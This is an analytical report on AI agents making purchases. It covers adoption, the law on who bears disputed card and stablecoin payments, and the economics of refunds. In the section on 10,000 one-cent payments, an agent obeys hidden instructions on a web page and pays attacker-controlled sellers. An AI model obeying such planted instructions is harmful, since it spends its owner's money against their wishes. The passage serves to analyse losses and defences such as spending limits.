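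A consumer agent such as Dots may need little new payment technology. A person who connects an existing store account usually has a card and a delivery address saved there, and the agent can use both. The seller pays its normal card fee and waits the normal time for its money. If purchases by Dots and Muse grow quickly in 2027, that growth will mostly rely on payment systems that predate both agents.

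### Why card fees don't explain slow consumer adoption

In macro commerce, when an agent buys a $300 flight with its owner's card, the airline pays the same fee and waits just as long for its money as if the owner had bought it. People make a huge number of online purchases on these terms, so the fee and the wait can't be what stops agents from doing the same.

Issuing banks also seem mostly ready. Vaughn quotes an estimate from Tim Joslyn, technology chief of the payment company Paymentology, that 99% of issuers' processing systems can already handle agents' payments. Joslyn's company sells such systems, but his estimate is consistent with acquirers' confidence in their own systems.

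Trust is part of the explanation, but even a careful shopper who trusted Visa completely could reasonably choose to pay without the agent, because they may have little to gain from its help. Once an agent has found the right product, paying takes perhaps 30 seconds. If the shopper's time is worth $30 an hour, letting the agent pay saves 25 cents. If a wrong order costs $20 in postage and trouble, letting the agent pay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a wrong order by less than 1.25 percentage points.

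Delegating the payment makes more sense when the shopper can't be there at the right moment. An agent can wait for a price to fall below $200 or a sold-out item to return, then buy at any hour. Price drops and restocks were two of the most popular reasons for automatic ordering in the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, at 20% each. Products built for these cases might do better than ones that only add a payment button to a chat.

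Agents also need to get better at shopping. On 5 November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 AI models from 12 labs attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV for someone who hadn't fully explained what they wanted. A model had to find out enough to justify its choice, and had to buy nothing if no product was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%.

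A failed run doesn't always mean a wrong product, because a model could choose well and still fail for asking too few questions. But even in the best result, nearly one run in five failed, and shoppers who have seen an assistant misunderstand them have some reason to check the cart. The benchmark is also a useful exception to Visa's usual emphasis on payment security, since better security won't stop a model from buying the wrong TV.

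Micro commerce is different because card fees make a separate one-cent card payment unworkable. The surveys provide almost no evidence about it because their questions are about shopping. People may feel quite differently about an agent that spends two cents on a database query than about one that makes a $300 purchase.

In the Morning Consult survey, 60% of American adults wouldn't let AI spend any amount without approval. Taken literally, that would be a serious problem for agents that pay per query. If approving a query takes five seconds, approving a thousand would take about 83 minutes, and the agent would hardly be worth having. Many of those people might accept a $5 budget as approval for everything within it, but Visa's published results don't show whether they would. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 36% would let an agent spend on its own up to a set amount.

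### Why businesses may go first

Companies have long handled this kind of delegation. An employee who orders office supplies follows a purchasing policy, which might allow orders of up to $500 from approved suppliers at agreed prices. An agent can follow the same policy. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in September that business purchases may suit agents because they tend to follow explicit rules, according to PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026). The article names permission to spend as the biggest obstacle to agents' payments in general, and a purchasing policy provides much of that permission.

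Forestell also expects businesses to adopt agents faster than consumers, at least initially. The buyer and seller usually know each other, and much of the work, such as matching invoices to orders, is repetitive. The early promise that Hobart-Williams reported in business payments fits this view.

If agents catch on in purchasing between companies, settlement speed will matter even less to the buyer than it does in retail. Companies often negotiate to pay suppliers 30 days after delivery so they can keep their cash longer and check the goods first. An agent that paid in half a second would give up those benefits and serve the buyer badly. Suppliers would prefer to be paid sooner, but they could already ask for that before agents existed.

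## Disputes and legal responsibility

A purchasing policy can limit what an agent buys, but it doesn't determine who pays for the agent's mistakes. Visa lists four candidates: the person who gave the agent its task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the AI model, and the merchant. US law partly answers this for card payments. With stablecoins, the payer usually bears the loss because nobody has a duty to reverse the payment.

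### Who answers for a wrong purchase

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The booking meets all of the user's instructions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, so the ticket is probably useless.

The contract with the airline is probably binding. Most states have a law that lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks.

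The traveler could blame the platform instead. A human travel agent owes clients care and loyalty, but the standard summary of US agency law defines an agent as a person, so it is unclear whether software owes the same duties. Goodwin expects the outcome of these disputes to depend on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

A claim against the model's developer is harder still, because product liability law mainly covers injuries from dangerous products, not problems like a bad layover. Participants in a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium on agent payments doubted that many people would bring small claims of this kind, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online contracts.

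Most people will call their bank first, and the merchant will often end up paying. ChargebackHelp's *How Acquirers Can Prepare for Agentic Commerce* cites a survey in which 60% of acquirers held merchants responsible for refunds and chargebacks.

### What a card payer can recover

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what consumers owe for unauthorized payments, and the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorized.

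eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits how much a consumer owes for unauthorized debit payments. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing owes at most $50. Reporting later raises the limit to $500. A consumer who does not report an unauthorized payment on a statement within 60 days can also owe whatever the thief takes after that, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the loss.

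Credit card holders are liable for at most $50 in unauthorized payments. The card networks go further and promise them "zero liability", subject to conditions. The issuer refunds the customer first and can then pass the loss to the merchant's acquirer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This right matters more for agents' mistakes because it applies even to authorized payments. It may not help our traveler, though, since the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered. Goodwin warns that some buyers will describe a choice they dislike as a failed delivery, at the merchant's expense.

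Businesses have less protection than consumers. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't protect a software company that pays for API calls from its business account. State law governs the company's payment orders, and if the bank follows an agreed security procedure in good faith, the company generally has to honor even a payment it never authorized. This gap matters because companies and developers are the most likely early customers for micro commerce.

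### When the agent has permission

Federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, define a debit payment as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes payments by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. If you lend a friend your debit card for groceries and the friend buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund you.

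Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents and considers the bank's position largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear whether giving an agent access counts as handing over the card. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, sees a risk that agents will dramatically increase what banks owe.

One difficulty is that the exclusion applies to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organization. A company that runs the agent could be the person who received the card, as Goodwin's interpretation requires, but if the owner runs the agent at home, nobody else has received the card. The agent's mistakes would then probably count as the owner's payments, but after an attack the owner could argue that the attacker started the payments without authority. On this reading, someone running their own agent could have a better claim after an attack than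 a large platform's customer, which makes little sense as policy.

The credit card rule is broader. A payment counts as authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that others could reasonably believe the person had permission. A merchant that receives valid card details from a registered agent would probably believe the agent had permission, even if it had exceeded its instructions.

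Visa had added rules for purchases by AI agents to its public rulebook by April 2026, but Mastercard's public processing rules still didn't mention such purchases, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons. Visa requires platforms to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records.

The same rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish. Many people who told pollsters they would trust Visa with agents' transactions may expect it to cover an agent's mistakes, but this clause suggests that Visa mainly protects against fraud, not bad choices.

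A wrong purchase is also hard to prove. TinyFish reports that platforms must keep order confirmations, including the goods and price, for at least 120 days. But the rules don't require a record of why the agent chose those goods, and neither network's public guides include a dispute category for agents.

Regulators have done little to clarify these questions. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed guidance on applying Regulation E to newer digital payments, as Payments Dive reported, but it withdrew the guidance that May. Goodwin wrote in June 2026 that the existing legal framework didn't specifically address agents' payments. In August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) told members of Congress that consumer protection law plainly applies whether or not a company uses AI, and asked them to monitor how the law works for agents.

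### What a stablecoin payer can recover

With x402, neither the buyer nor the token's issuer has a right to reverse a completed payment. The seller can choose to send the money back in a new payment.

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, and the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation both require stablecoin issuers to hold reserves. Li and colleagues conclude that such laws protect a stablecoin's value but not the payments made with it. They help keep one USDC worth a dollar, but they don't protect a user whose agent sends that USDC to a fraudster.

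For card payments, EU law caps what consumers owe for unauthorized transactions and requires prompt refunds. It also requires strong customer authentication, a check that the account holder approved the payment, which is why Visa used passkeys in its European launch. This check is practical for buying a flight, but requiring it for every one-cent query would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

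Stablecoin issuers can often freeze tokens, but most require a request from a court or the police, according to FBT Gibbons. The blockchain can't reverse a payment, but the payer may still have a legal claim against the recipient. Neither option is much help in recovering a small payment, such as $100, from a stranger.

FBT Gibbons says Regulation E gives no protection on these payment systems. That is probably right when owners hold their own keys, because no financial institution holds the account. It is less certain when a company holds the wallet for a consumer. The CFPB counts any organization that holds a consumer's account as a financial institution, and its definition of a prepaid account includes one that people can load with funds and use to pay many unrelated merchants. It is unclear whether stablecoins count as "funds" here, a question the withdrawn guidance might have settled.

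### A case of 10,000 one-cent payments

Suppose a consumer's agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and makes 10,000 one-cent purchases, 1,000 from each of ten sellers. At one purchase a second, it spends $100 in under three hours. Some sellers are honest and deliver the data, while others belong to the attacker. Suppose also that each formal dispute costs the companies involved $20 in staff time.

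If the agent charged the card separately for each purchase, disputing every charge would cost $200,000. Card fees make separate charges unrealistic, though. If each of the ten sellers instead sent one $10 bill, disputing all ten would cost $200, twice the $100 at stake.

If the attacker had stolen the debit card details and used them directly, this would be ordinary fraud. Regulation E applies one limit to "a series of related unauthorized transfers", so the consumer would owe at most $50 in total after a prompt report, and probably nothing under the network's policy. A $50 limit for each one-cent payment would not protect the consumer.

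But here the agent made the payments, using card details the consumer had given to its platform. The bank could argue that the consumer authorized them, and the honest sellers could show that they delivered. The right to withdraw the agent's permission helps little, because the agent may finish paying before the consumer notices. The bank might still refund the $100, because investigating would cost more.

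If the agent paid by x402, the owner can get a full list of payments from the blockchain, which may be better evidence than a card statement. Refunds would also be cheap. At Coinbase's price of a tenth of a cent per transaction, ten sellers could return the whole $100 for one cent in total.

Nobody can make the sellers return the money. If finding and contacting each seller takes ten minutes and the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, trying all ten costs $50. That is worthwhile only if the owner expects to recover at least half the money, which is optimistic when the attacker owns some of the addresses.

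If the owner holds $10 of prepaid credit with each of ten sellers, the agent can't pay anyone else, so an attacker would struggle to direct money to their own address. Credit that works with only one seller generally isn't a prepaid account under Regulation E, so the owner depends on each seller's terms. An honest seller can easily restore the credit and has some reason to do so if it wants to keep the customer.

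A single balance that can be spent with many sellers, such as a marketplace account, is more likely to qualify. The consumer would then have rights similar to a debit card holder's, with the same uncertainty about authorization, but could make one complaint to one company.

| Route | Claims | Cost of pursuing them | What the owner can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, separate charges | 10,000 | $200,000 | Law and network rules, if the payments count as unauthorized |
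| Card, one bill per seller | 10 | $200 | Same |
| x402 | 10 requests | $50 of the owner's time | Sellers' goodwill, or a lawsuit |
| Credit with each seller | 10 requests | Up to $50 of the owner's time | Each seller's terms |
| One marketplace balance | 1 | $20 | Possibly Regulation E, plus the marketplace's terms |

A $5 daily spending limit would have cut the loss to $5 on any of these routes. For payments this small, preventing most of the loss costs far less than recovering it.

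### How much of the saving would protection use up?

Part of a card fee pays for fraud cover and dispute handling, so comparing it with the fee for a stablecoin transfer that includes neither overstates the stablecoin's price advantage. But Li and colleagues point out that the interchange in the card fee also funds rewards and interest-free credit, so protection accounts for only part of the price difference.

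European card fees suggest that protecting cardholders can be fairly cheap. The EU caps interchange at 0.2% of the price for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for consumer credit cards, yet cardholders there have strong legal protection. Visa's general US rates for online credit purchases are far higher, at 1.89% to 2.60% plus 10 cents. However, European banks may recover some of their costs through account charges, and merchants in both places bear many of the losses from disputes on top of their fees.

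A rough calculation shows how much of the stablecoin saving might survive. Let x be the share of payments that end in a dispute and a refund, p the price, and h the cost of handling a dispute. Protection then adds this much to the average payment:

cost of protection = x(p + h)

Suppose x is 0.1%, h is $20, and a seller groups 1,000 one-cent calls into a single $10 payment. The card fee is 59 cents. With stablecoins, Stripe's fee and one signature from a Coinbase wallet cost 15.5 cents, which saves 43.5 cents. Protection adds 3 cents, so about 93% of the saving remains.

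This calculation is unfavorable to stablecoins because it includes the cost of every refund for them but only the fee for cards. The result also depends heavily on x, the share of payments that end in a dispute and a refund. If x were about 1.5%, the cost of protection would cancel the entire saving. Nobody knows the figure for agents, but it could well be higher than for people, given how often AI models failed Visa's shopping tests.

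Stablecoins may not save money on larger purchases. A buyer who has to purchase stablecoins for the $300 flight already pays more than the card fee, and protection equal to a card's would add to that cost.

Protecting a one-cent payment on its own costs about 2 cents, twice the payment itself. That is much cheaper than a 30-cent card fee, but no sensible buyer would pay it. Nearly all the cost comes from handling disputes one at a time. If one claim covered 1,000 related payments, as it could in our case, protection would cost about 0.003 cents per payment.

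### Escrow and refunds

Some services, such as the one Virtuals runs, offer escrow, which can add some protection to stablecoin payments. Escrow works well against a seller that takes the money and delivers nothing, but it doesn't help much when somebody has hijacked the agent, because the agent may confirm the delivery. To protect the owner in that case, the service would have to hold the money for, say, 24 hours so that the owner could cancel. The seller would then wait about as long as for a fast card settlement and lose much of the benefit of using a blockchain.

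Depositing and releasing the money also requires at least two transactions, which add 0.2 cents at Coinbase's facilitator price. That is 20% of a one-cent payment, so a single deposit would have to cover many purchases.

A refund scheme also needs rules about who can ask for money back, what they have to prove and who decides. Card networks have such rules, and the Consumer Bankers Association suggests private rules that would bind AI developers, merchants and banks. The idea is sensible, though the association's members would benefit if agents' payments stayed within a system like the one they already run.

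One symposium participant suggested that states license AI providers and require bonds to cover customers' losses, but others worried about the burden on startups. According to the white paper, money transmission licenses for 49 states can cost more than $1 million and take two years to get. A similar system for agents would keep out many small companies, including some that now offer cheap payments.

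### Do one-cent purchases need protection?

Buyers arguably don't need refunds on one-cent purchases. If a seller delivers a useless record, the buyer loses a cent and can use another seller. At $30 an hour, five seconds spent complaining would cost more than four cents. With a spending limit, the buyer can treat the occasional bad purchase as part of the price.

This is a good argument for doing without individual refunds, but their absence makes it easier for dishonest sellers to cheat buyers. Suppose a seller makes a million one-cent sales a month and fails to deliver on a tenth of them. It collects $1,000 a month for things it never delivered, and no single buyer loses enough to complain.

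Card networks partly deter sellers from cheating, because a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its card processing. x402 has no chargebacks, and reviews in the agent registries are easy to fake. Facilitators could help by collecting complaints and refusing to process payments for sellers that cheat. Most active merchants on Base rely on one operator's facilitator, so that company alone could make a large difference, though a banned seller could open a new address or settle payments itself.
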